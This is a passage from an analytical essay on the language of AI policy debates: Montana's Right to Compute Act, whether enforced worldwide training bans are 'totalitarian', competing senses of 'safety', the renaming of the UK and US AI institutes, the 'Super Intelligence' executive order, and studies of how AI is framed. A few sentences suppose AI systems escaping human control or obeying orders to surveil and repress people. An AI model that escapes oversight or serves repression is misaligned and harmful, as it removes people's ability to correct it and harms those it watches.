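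The Act's main effect is to shift the burden of proof to the government. *The Right to Compute*, an essay supporting the Act, explains that American judges normally uphold an economic regulation if they can think of any rational justification for it, even one the legislature never considered. Under the Act, the government has to supply both the justification and the evidence. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, Morabito, who works for the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), praised a similar bill for protecting "individual liberties" and making agencies concentrate on "tangible, proven threats". ALEC writes model bills for state legislators, and its *Right to Compute Act* repeats Montana's central clause word for word.

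In neutral terms, the Act makes it harder for state and local government to limit what people do with computers. Its classification premise is that using computational resources is an exercise of property rights and free expression. Its value premise is that governments should restrict those rights only for very strong reasons. Both premises are persuasive when applied to a novelist with a laptop. But the Act defines computational resources as any tools or infrastructure that facilitate any form of computation, which also covers a very large data centre. The argument is weakest when it uses support for the novelist's freedom to justify protecting the data centre, because local governments routinely decide where large industrial buildings may go, and few people see that as an attack on a fundamental right.

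Supporters can answer that freedom of the press would mean little if it did not cover printing presses. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article, presents a related argument about federal law: people use AI to produce text, images and music, so a cap on computation might restrict expression. This is a serious reason to examine such a cap closely, but a weaker reason to apply the strictest standard to a rule about noise or water, since a city may also tell a newspaper where to put its presses.

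The consequences are already visible in Montana, where Yellowstone County's commissioners were unsure whether they could legally regulate a proposed 5,000-acre data centre (Vanderby, 2026, *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation*). "We don't know what we have the power to do," their chair said. More than 7,000 people had signed a petition to require the approval of two-thirds of county voters for any such development. The Act protects the company's freedom from local restrictions on building and using computing equipment, while the petitioners wanted the freedom to decide together what gets built near them. Berlin would have classed the petitioners' freedom as a form of positive liberty, which a permanent minority could reasonably fear.

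A lawsuit may clarify how far the Act reaches. In October 2026 the city of Missoula extended its restrictions on data centres by broadening the definition of "data center", which city staff said closed a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). CubCloud AI, a local company, sued in November, arguing that the ordinance serves no compelling interest and is too broad (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The company's lawyers' organisation says the city considers data centres "the wrong type of business". "Loophole" implies that the old definition let something through by accident, while "the wrong type of business" implies prejudice. The court will have to decide what harm the ordinance prevents and whether a narrower rule would have prevented it.

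As Morabito says, the right to compute is not "a blank check". Montana's open-ended list of compelling interests includes fraud, harmful deepfakes and the nuisances that data centres create. The Act also requires a risk management policy when certain AI systems control critical infrastructure. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature would also have required operators to be able to disable the AI, but the final version dropped that requirement.

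The Act may not give individuals much protection from the state legislature, which can amend or repeal an ordinary statute. Cities and counties cannot, so in practice the "right" may shift authority from local to state government as much as it limits government overall.

Other states have considered similar bills. New Hampshire's House passed one in March 2026 after a 15–0 committee vote, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, Hedger (2026) supported the bill on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, under the motto "Defending Free Speech and Free Enterprise Online". The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* also expresses approval in its title.

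Critics of right-to-compute laws use emotive wording too. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that the laws were spreading "quietly" and, "conveniently", during a boom in data centre construction. The headline suggests a link between the laws and rising electricity bills, but Montana's Act has no provision on electricity prices. A critic could argue that the Act raises bills by preventing local limits on data centres, but would need evidence of which projects it had allowed and how they affected local prices.

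### What makes a government totalitarian

"Totalitarian" has a narrower descriptive meaning than "freedom", at least among scholars. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features that such regimes share:

- an official ideology that covers all of life
- a single mass party, usually under one leader
- terror, which a secret police carries out
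- a near-monopoly of mass communication
- a near-monopoly of weapons
- central control of the whole economy

They treated these as a cluster and warned against judging a government by one or two of them. Every modern state tries to monopolise heavy weapons, for example, and democracies have sometimes directed large parts of their economies.

Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) focused on the aims of Hitler's and Stalin's regimes. She thought they had attempted something new, which she called total domination. An ordinary tyrant crushes political opposition but may leave people's private lives alone. These regimes isolated people from one another, explained all of history through a single ideology, and used terror even after they had defeated their real opponents. The concentration camps were central to Arendt's account because there the regimes tried to destroy people's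 capacity to act spontaneously.

Three proposals for regulating AI give different results when compared with the six features. A testing rule would require developers to test large models before release. A register would require owners of advanced AI chips to tell a government agency where the chips are. A worldwide ban would forbid anyone to train models above a certain size, and governments would enforce it through inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, force.

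| Feature | Testing rule | Chip register | Enforced worldwide ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official ideology | No | No | No |
| Single party | No | No | No |
| Terror | No | No | No, though it needs inspectors and penalties |
| Control of communication | No | No | Possibly, if it restricts the publication of AI research |
| Monopoly of weapons | No | No | No, though states may threaten force against violators |
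| Control of the economy | Conditions on one product | Records of one product | A prohibition in one industry and close supervision of chips |

None of the three is totalitarian by this standard or comes near Arendt's description, but the ban differs in kind from the testing rule. In a 2023 article for *Time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A person can reasonably find these proposals alarming without believing they are totalitarian.

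The charge of totalitarianism makes more sense as a prediction. In a 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel warned of a "one-world totalitarian state" and argued that people tend to answer existential risks by proposing world government. In neutral terms, Thiel claims that an authority strong enough to prevent such dangers everywhere would go on to control much else. This is a claim about what institutions do once they have power. Evidence can count for or against it, and it does not follow from the definition of "totalitarian".

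### The argument without the word

Critics of a pause developed this prediction into a detailed argument in 2023. It does not assume that supporters of a pause want a tyranny, and it can do without the word "totalitarian" entirely:

1. A long pause works only if every country capable of building advanced AI takes part, because a country that cheats could become far richer and stronger than the rest.
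2. Training a given model gets cheaper over time, so more and more people become able to break the rules.
3. Enforcing the pause would therefore require a worldwide authority with growing powers of surveillance and coercion.
4. Such an authority might keep its powers permanently or use them for other purposes.
5. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be a catastrophe comparable to the one that the pause was meant to prevent.

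Parts of the argument are older than the debate about a pause. In the 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes had softened partly because their people and leaders could see richer and freer countries abroad. A world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

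In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what it would take to survive a technology that let almost anyone cause mass destruction. One possibility was to monitor everybody constantly through a device worn around the neck. Bostrom called it a "freedom tag", an Orwellian name he chose deliberately as a reminder of how a government could misuse the device.

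The second premise matters most, as rough arithmetic shows. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in ten years. Better methods also reduce the computing needed. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computing needed in computer vision, where programs learn to recognise images, had been halving about every nine months. If both trends continued, the same run would cost roughly $600 in ten years. Inspectors might keep track of everyone who could spend $6 million on computing, but they would struggle to track everyone who could spend $600, including a great many students.

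The estimate for computer vision is uncertain and may not apply to other kinds of AI. A strict pause would also slow progress in both chips and methods, since fewer people would work on them. But slowing progress in methods would mean restricting research and the exchange of ideas, and the argument about freedom is strongest against those restrictions. A supporter of a very long pause therefore has to choose between policing ideas and policing ever smaller amounts of computing. A pause of two or three years would hardly raise this problem.

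Some critics argue that a pause would either fail because it was not really global or be dangerous because it was. The Internet Governance Project, for example, argues that the major powers do not trust one another enough to stop and that no one could compel a large state to comply. It says a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide". These two objections support each other less than they seem to. States that are too suspicious to let in a few inspectors are also unlikely to set up a world government. The danger of tyranny is greatest if cooperation turns out to be much easier than these critics expect.

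### Replies to the argument

Supporters of regulation can reply that most proposals don't require anything like a world authority. A testing rule applies to the few companies that build the largest models, and national officials can enforce it with fines. Even a short international pause could begin with large data centres, which are hard to hide, and the few firms that make the most advanced chips. This reply defeats the argument as an objection to AI regulation in general, but it doesn't address the objection to a ban lasting decades.

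Critics respond that temporary measures tend to become permanent. In 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear plants, then decided to close all of them. But biologists who paused certain genetic experiments in 1974 resumed them under new guidelines within a few years. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests above ground has lasted more than sixty years, and bans on human cloning have lasted decades. None of these measures produced a police state, even when they became permanent, so the risk that a ban will last is separate from the risk that it will lead to lasting tyranny.

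Existing treaties also show that intrusive inspection is compatible with free societies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants in countries that remain democracies. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites. But these systems have serious limits. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention. Critics add that advanced AI would be much more useful than nerve gas, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. The treaties are good evidence against the claim that worldwide inspection leads to tyranny, but weaker evidence that inspection could hold back a cheap and profitable technology for decades.

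The most important reply is that a world without AI regulation might also end in tyranny. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems doing this work might not refuse, and they could monitor far more conversations than human informers ever did. Some people support a pause partly to gain time to prevent this. Caplan also worried about technology that would help totalitarian rulers stay in power, so both sides can draw on his essay.

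If this reply is right, the critics' argument is incomplete, because they count the risk of tyranny from a pause but not from unregulated AI. Suppose, for illustration, that without a pause there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2% chance of lasting tyranny, and that a pause changes these to 6% and 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and never occur together, the pause lowers the total risk slightly, from 12% to 11%. If the chance of tyranny without a pause is 5% instead, because unregulated AI also makes tyranny more likely, the pause lowers the total from 15% to 11%. But if cheating keeps the pause from reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, that risk stays at 10%, and the pause raises the original total from 12% to 15%. Nobody knows the real figures, but each side's case depends on how they compare.

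A weakness of the reply is that governments might forbid companies to develop advanced AI while secretly continuing to develop it themselves, in military or intelligence agencies. Such a selective pause would put the technology in the hands of the organisations best placed to use it for repression. Whether a pause makes tyranny more or less likely therefore depends heavily on whether the rules bind governments and who can check that they comply.

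### When the word moves to another proposal

The prediction about permanent surveillance is a serious objection to a worldwide ban that lasts for decades, but it is misleading when a speaker applies it to a testing rule. The audience may remember the airstrikes and the monitored chips, and so be alarmed by a law that requires a company to submit a safety report. American politicians have long used "socialist" in a similar way, for policies far from state ownership of industry.

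A critic can argue that a testing rule would lead to a worldwide ban, but has to explain the steps between them. Those steps are easier to explain for a chip register than for a testing rule. Enforcing a ban would require knowing where the chips are, so a register could be a step towards one, and it is reasonable to ask who may use its records and when they must be deleted. A testing rule provides much less of what enforcement would require.

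Supporters can make the opposite mistake by giving a strong proposal a mild name. "Pause" suggests something short that ends by itself. An indefinite moratorium with military enforcement does neither, yet people often call it a pause too. Someone who accepts a "pause" while picturing six months of voluntary restraint has not accepted such a moratorium. Stating how long the measure would last, whom it would bind and how governments would enforce it removes the ambiguity. It also lets opponents direct any charge of tyranny at the right proposal.

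## "Safety", "security" and "Super Intelligence" as official names

Governments and companies often use approving words in the names of laws, agencies and policies, and "safety" is a common choice in AI policy. Like "freedom", the word leaves much unstated. MacCallum's formula for freedom has three elements to specify, and a claim that an AI system is safe has four: whom it is safe for, what it is safe from, how safe it is, and who judges.

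### What "safe" leaves unstated

People who argue about AI policy use the word in at least four senses.

| Sense | Safe for whom | From what | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Users and bystanders | Injury or loss from a badly designed product | Records of accidents, complaints and lawsuits |
| Child safety | Users under 18 | Sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, manipulation | Tests with simulated young users |
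| Prevention of catastrophe | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Mass-casualty attacks, or AI systems that escape human control | Tests for dangerous abilities, since nobody can wait for the accident |
| Reliability | Whoever depends on the output | Errors and breakdowns | The error rate on the intended task |

A system can be safe in one sense and dangerous in another. A model that follows instructions accurately is reliable, but the same accuracy makes it more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A chatbot that can't help anyone build a weapon may still give a fourteen-year-old harmful advice about dieting.

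Critics and companies can therefore argue about different harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent research group AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude, has focused on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected the harm that current systems do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If Anthropic replied with the results of its tests of whether its models help with biological weapons, Khlaaf could accept all of them and still maintain the complaint.

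How much risk is acceptable depends on what might go wrong. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for a program that sorts email. But a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten million people would mean an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and most people would want the risk to be much lower.

There is also a dispute over who should judge what is safe. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French developer Mistral objected to a report on companies' safety practices because it penalised open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. Mistral said its customers could build in the controls they needed, and that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. This argument is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but much weaker for a fraudster,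 who can download the same model and has no reason to add controls.

"Security" is a little more specific than "safety". Engineers generally use "security" for protection against deliberate attack, and "safety" for protection against accidents as well. In government documents, "security" often means national security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 order behind the early-access scheme for new models, refers to "new national security considerations" and to refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". A reader who took "security" in the title to mean consumer protection would misunderstand the order.

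### Agreement on the word, disagreement on the rule

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) began its list of principles with the requirement that AI "must be safe and secure". Nobody campaigns for unsafe AI, so the value premise in the four-step test holds, and the disagreement is about which rules deserve to be called safety rules.

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 show how much room that leaves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. But MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three.

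The difference between requiring approval and only giving the regulator a power to block matters most when the regulator does nothing. A slow or understaffed agency keeps a model off the market if the law requires approval, but lets it through if the agency can only block. A voter who wants "AI safety" hasn't yet chosen between these rules, and polls that set safety against innovation don't require that choice.

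The same thing can happen with a statement of principle. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The trade publication CIO Dive reported that more than 300 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it did not commit them to any particular rule, so a company could sign and keep building larger models.

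### Is Anthropic "a safe AI company"?

On 18 November 2026 the same organisation published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

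The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop the unilateral pause commitments in its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, summarised the original promise as a commitment that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it came to believe that their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

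Some insiders had made similar complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Coxon also wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Coxon also said that Anthropic's staff are in the race because they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they have the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely. When the company revised its policy in February, it gave the related reason that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This fits its June post in favour of an "option to slow", since a company can support a joint slowdown and still refuse to stop by itself.

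The two sides apply different standards. Anthropic compares itself with whoever would otherwise be in the lead, while the signers use "safe" as a standard that a company can fail even if all its competitors do worse. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careless company builds the most powerful systems first and 5% if Anthropic does. Anthropic could truthfully claim to have halved the risk, and the signers could still answer that no regulator would let an airline run a 5% risk of killing its passengers.

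They also disagree about whether Anthropic's presence makes every other company hurry. If it does, the risk might have been only 4% without Anthropic, and the comparative argument would fail on its own terms. Nobody has a good way to measure this. The old commitment to pause mattered partly because it gave outsiders a condition to hold the company to without having to settle what its rivals would do. The condition was not very exact, since Anthropic itself would have judged whether its systems met it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that fundraising and competition shaped the company's decisions more than its formal guardrails did.

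The breadth of the signatures is impressive, but it also makes their meaning less clear. Someone who wants AI development to speed up can hardly want the same rule as someone who wants it to stop, so they may agree on almost nothing except that Anthropic isn't safe. A statement calling for a specific rule for the company, such as a ban on using AI to build more capable AI until outside inspectors approve, would have been more informative, though it would probably have lost some signers.

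### Two institutes drop "safety"

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and research their risks. Its founding policy paper listed four subjects for testing: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society (including biased output), the security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its press release, the government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work would not change, and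 its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

Both men were mostly right about the catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. That subject fits the old name better than the new one, since an AI system can escape human control without any attacker. But the government had now removed bias from the founding list. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, criticised this exclusion in particular.

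To other critics, the renaming looked like a gesture towards Washington. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told other governments that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The critics may be right, but their claim is about motive, which the press release couldn't confirm or refute.

The American institute changed more. The Commerce Department set it up in late 2023 to develop standards and tests for AI safety and security, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to evaluate new risks and known harms. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order after taking office in January 2025. A replacement order, reproduced by the legal reference site CustomsMobile, required officials to review everything agencies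 had done under Biden's.

On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The announcement described the renamed centre as "pro-innovation, pro-science", implying that the institute had been neither.

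Under the new mandate, the centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. But Lutnick also gave it two jobs that had little to do with the old name: to assess foreign AI systems for security flaws and malign influence, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The first job led to an evaluation, published in September 2025, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the centre judged less capable and less secure than American ones. The second made the centre an advocate for the companies whose products it tests, at least when it deals with foreign governments.

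Some of the change came before the new name. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". One anonymous partner feared that systems that discriminate by income or other characteristics would now go unchecked. Britain had told its institute not to work on bias, whereas the American institute kept the word and gave it a new meaning. "Bias" is a loaded word, and people's disapproval of unfair treatment of minorities now attached to political slant in a chatbot's answers. This is close to Stevenson's persuasive definition, though political slant is also an ordinary meaning of "bias".

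### "Super Intelligence"

Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, renamed the technology. According to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any setting the order covers.

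The administration objected to what the old name suggests. Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the word implied mere copying of human thought. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both statements. The objection has some merit, because "artificial" can describe a real thing, as in artificial light, or an imitation, as in artificial flowers, and a newcomer might not know which sense applies.

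The name "Super Intelligence" has a connotation too, that the systems it covers are exceptionally intelligent, and in most cases this is false. The order defines the term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law, available from the legal database Counsel Stack, covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of goals that people set. Spam filters and programs that recommend films both meet this definition.

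The name was also already "an existing term of art", as *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) put it. Researchers write it as one word and generally mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The order therefore widens what a familiar term covers, as a persuasive definition does, but it is less clear that the term had much approval to carry over. Many people who used "superintelligence" before 2026 did so to warn against it. Even Trump seems to have felt this unease. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him saying in December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

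The older meaning matters to people who want to ban superintelligence and leave the rest of AI legal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban on 23 September, six days before the order (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, a ban on it would, in that vocabulary, include spam filters. The bill can define the term, but a slogan or headline has no room for the definition. Whether or not anyone intended it, the order makes the proposal sound more extreme than it is.

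Other politicians have resisted the change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models that meet or nearly meet the term's older, stricter standard. Trump has called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

#### Did anything change besides the name?

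The law has changed very little so far. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and scope. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the immediate effect is that organisations have to manage two vocabularies, which may describe the same systems in one setting and different systems in another.

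The next step, a legal definition, could matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a definition of Super Intelligence that reflects systems able to "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Schlangen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Has a New Name*, warned that if such a demanding definition replaced the present one, everyday government algorithms could fall outside federal oversight unnoticed. A program that flags benefit claims for investigation, for example, can do serious harm even though it is far from superintelligent. Schlangen proposed creating a separate category for the most advanced systems, keeping the existing rules for everything else, and publishing a table of every law that the new definition would affect.

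If Congress accepted a narrow definition of "Super Intelligence", the name would have changed the mandate, whereas at the American institute the name and the mandate changed more or less together. The administration would not have to argue that benefit algorithms need less supervision, because they would fall outside the definition. This is a prediction, and the definition, which Congress would have to vote for, may turn out quite differently.

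Some smaller errors have already happened. Schlangen found that the FBI had misquoted a 2019 law, changing "any artificial system" to "any super system". Inside the Suits pointed out that the fact sheet referred to the previous administration's "SI policies", a term that administration never used. These are factual errors, and readers who approve of the new name have as much reason to object to them as anyone else.

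Critics, however, object mainly to the order's timing and purpose. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House presented the order together with a voluntary accord with technology companies, and that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with those companies over regulating them. The critics may be right that the name was meant to make people more enthusiastic about the technology and less inclined to regulate it. But it could do the reverse if "super" makes the technology sound more powerful and therefore more frightening.

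#### Whether the new names persuaded anyone

No document about the three renamings compares people's opinions before and after reading the new name, so none can show whether the names changed how anyone judged a policy. The closest evidence is an online vote that Trump held before signing the order. Stanciuc reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The alternative was "superior intelligence", so nobody could vote to keep the old name, and the voters were people who follow Trump on his own social network. The vote also measured which name people preferred, not whether a name changed their view of a policy.

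Records of compliance don't show whether the new name changed anyone's judgment either. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov website on 2 October and none on 29 October, after the site had become SI.gov. This shows only that officials changed their words as the president had told them to. Polls taken before and after the order wouldn't isolate the effect of the name, because the accord with the companies came out on the same day.

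A survey experiment that compared the two names could do better, but it would still have the problem Dafoe and colleagues identified, because respondents can also infer from the new name who is probably speaking. A Democrat who disliked a rule for "Super Intelligence" might be reacting to the word "super", the thought of superhuman machines, or Trump. A reaction to Trump would have been an unlikely explanation before September 2026.

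## Which frames dominate public debate and policy documents

An official name reflects one government's choice of words, so researchers who want to know which ways of presenting AI are common have to classify thousands or even millions of speeches, posts and documents. They mostly look for emphasis frames, such as a focus on economic growth or on discrimination. On American social media between 2017 and 2019, the economic frame was much more common than the others, though members of Congress talked more and more about ethics. Since then, competition with China has become a standard argument against regulation.

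### How researchers code frames

Researchers traditionally read each text and record its frames according to written instructions, called a codebook. Readers can still disagree, since a sentence like "America must lead in trustworthy AI" could be about ethics or about beating other countries. Careful studies therefore have a second person record the frames in some of the texts, and they report how often the two readers agree.

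Researchers can't read five million posts, so they often use a dictionary, which is a list of words for each frame. A program assigns the frame to any text that contains one of the words. This is inexpensive and consistent. Because it ignores context, though, it can identify a text's subject fairly well but not which side the writer is on. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used dictionaries in which "freedom", "safe" and "threaten" indicate an ethics frame and "billions" indicates an innovation frame. These rules give "AI laws threaten our freedom" the same frame as a plea for stricter AI laws, and they assign the innovation frame to a report that a faulty system cost taxpayers billions.

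A long newspaper article is also much more likely than a tweet to contain "change" or "business", two more of Schiff's innovation words. This probably helps explain why, in any given week, more than 90% of *New York Times* articles on AI counted as being about innovation.

The choice of texts can affect a study's findings as much as how they are coded. People who add the hashtag #AI to a post are not typical citizens, and a government's list of its important documents may omit those that embarrass it.

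### Three frames on Twitter and in Congress

Schiff's innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth, productivity and new businesses. The ethics frame is about harm and fairness, including bias, privacy and unemployment. The competition frame presents AI as a contest between countries, especially the United States and China.

The study covers 2017 to 2019. For the public, Schiff collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI. For policymakers, the data were 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, about one in 750 of the roughly 1.1 million tweets they sent. Schiff also used 5,773 *New York Times* articles as a sign of the national mood.

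Schiff kept a word in a frame's dictionary if at least 75% of its uses in a random sample fitted that frame, and read 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional tweets to check the results. When the program found an ethics frame in a public tweet, it was right 96% of the time, but it missed 30% of the public tweets that Schiff judged to have one. Correcting for both errors would raise the ethics share from 5% of public tweets to about 7%, still far below the share for innovation. However, Schiff built the dictionaries as well as checking them, and did not check the program's results for newspaper articles.

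| Frame | Share of public tweets | Share of congressional tweets | Extra congressional tweets in a busy week for the public | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 0.46 (20% above average) | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 0.26 (13%) | 0.149 |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 0.03 (4%) | 0.733 |
| All AI tweets | 100% | 100% | 1.49 (22%) | 0.003 |

A tweet could have several frames or none, and at least 72% of the public's tweets had none of the three. Innovation therefore dominated only relative to the other two frames.

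The averages also don't show how rapidly framing changed in Congress. Ethics rose from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half of congressional AI tweets by the end of 2019, overtaking innovation, while competition rose from about zero to a quarter. Among the public, ethics grew only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Schiff also reports a rise in the *Times*, from about 70% of articles to more than 90%. Those figures are inconsistent with the study's own totals, which imply an average of 68%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

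#### Did the public influence Congress?

To trace influence, Schiff counted each group's weekly messages and tested whether one group's busy weeks were also busy for another. The statistical model, ARIMA, allows for trends and for the tendency of one busy week to follow another. The last two columns of the table show what happened in Congress when the public's count rose by one standard deviation. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong.

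In such weeks, Congress sent 1.49 more AI tweets than its average of 6.66. Innovation was the only frame with a statistically clear link of its own. More coverage in the *Times* was similarly associated with 13% more congressional tweets about AI in general and 18% more about innovation. In the other direction, a busy week in Congress was associated with only 2% more tweets from the public. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI, but only when the public discusses AI in general or its economic side.

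The direction of influence is less certain than these percentages suggest. The model compares counts from the same week, so it cannot show who spoke first, and the link between the public and Congress was about equally significant in both directions (p-values of 0.003 and 0.002). The percentages differ so much partly because a series of about seven tweets a week fluctuates far more, relative to its average, than one of 31,000.

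A second model, a vector autoregression, included all three groups and the two previous weeks. In this model, the public accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress accounted for hardly any of the variation in the public's. This supports Schiff's conclusion. But simpler models that relied only on earlier weeks showed no significant effect, and a product launch or a scandal could have prompted all three groups to tweet at the same time.

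It is also uncertain whether Congress responded more to talk of innovation than to talk of ethics. The two estimates differ by 0.2 tweets a week, which is about the size of the uncertainty in either one. In a separate check on legislators who tweeted often about AI, the estimate for innovation was about eight times the estimate for ethics, so Schiff may well be right. If so, legislators may listen selectively, or, as Schiff suspects, the Twitter users who discuss AI may be unusually interested in its commercial uses.

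### Ethics in the mission statement, growth in the budget

An earlier study, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), coded 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Federal officials had to make proposals in these documents, whereas legislators choose what to tweet about.

Ethics was prominent in general statements of purpose, but most of the events and statistics that officials cited as evidence concerned the economy or foreign rivals. Most of their proposals were also traditional: research funding, military uses, access to data and training for skilled workers. Almost all the documents called for public participation, yet most of the concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

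Even ethical concerns often served an economic purpose. Officials promoted "trustworthy" AI partly because people would otherwise be reluctant to use it. A 2020 executive order that Schiff quotes states that "adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust". A keyword dictionary would count that sentence under ethics because it contains "trust", although the argument is at least half commercial.

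Privacy, transparency and trust received more attention than fairness, inequality and human rights. Schiff tentatively suggests that this is because privacy seems to have technical solutions, whereas reducing inequality might conflict with the goal of rapid innovation. Officials could therefore approve of every item on the list but act on only the easier ones.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

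In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 of them. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) classified them all with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and read 45 closely.

| Submitter | Comments | Who belongs to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | Large firms such as OpenAI, Google, IBM and Lockheed Martin |
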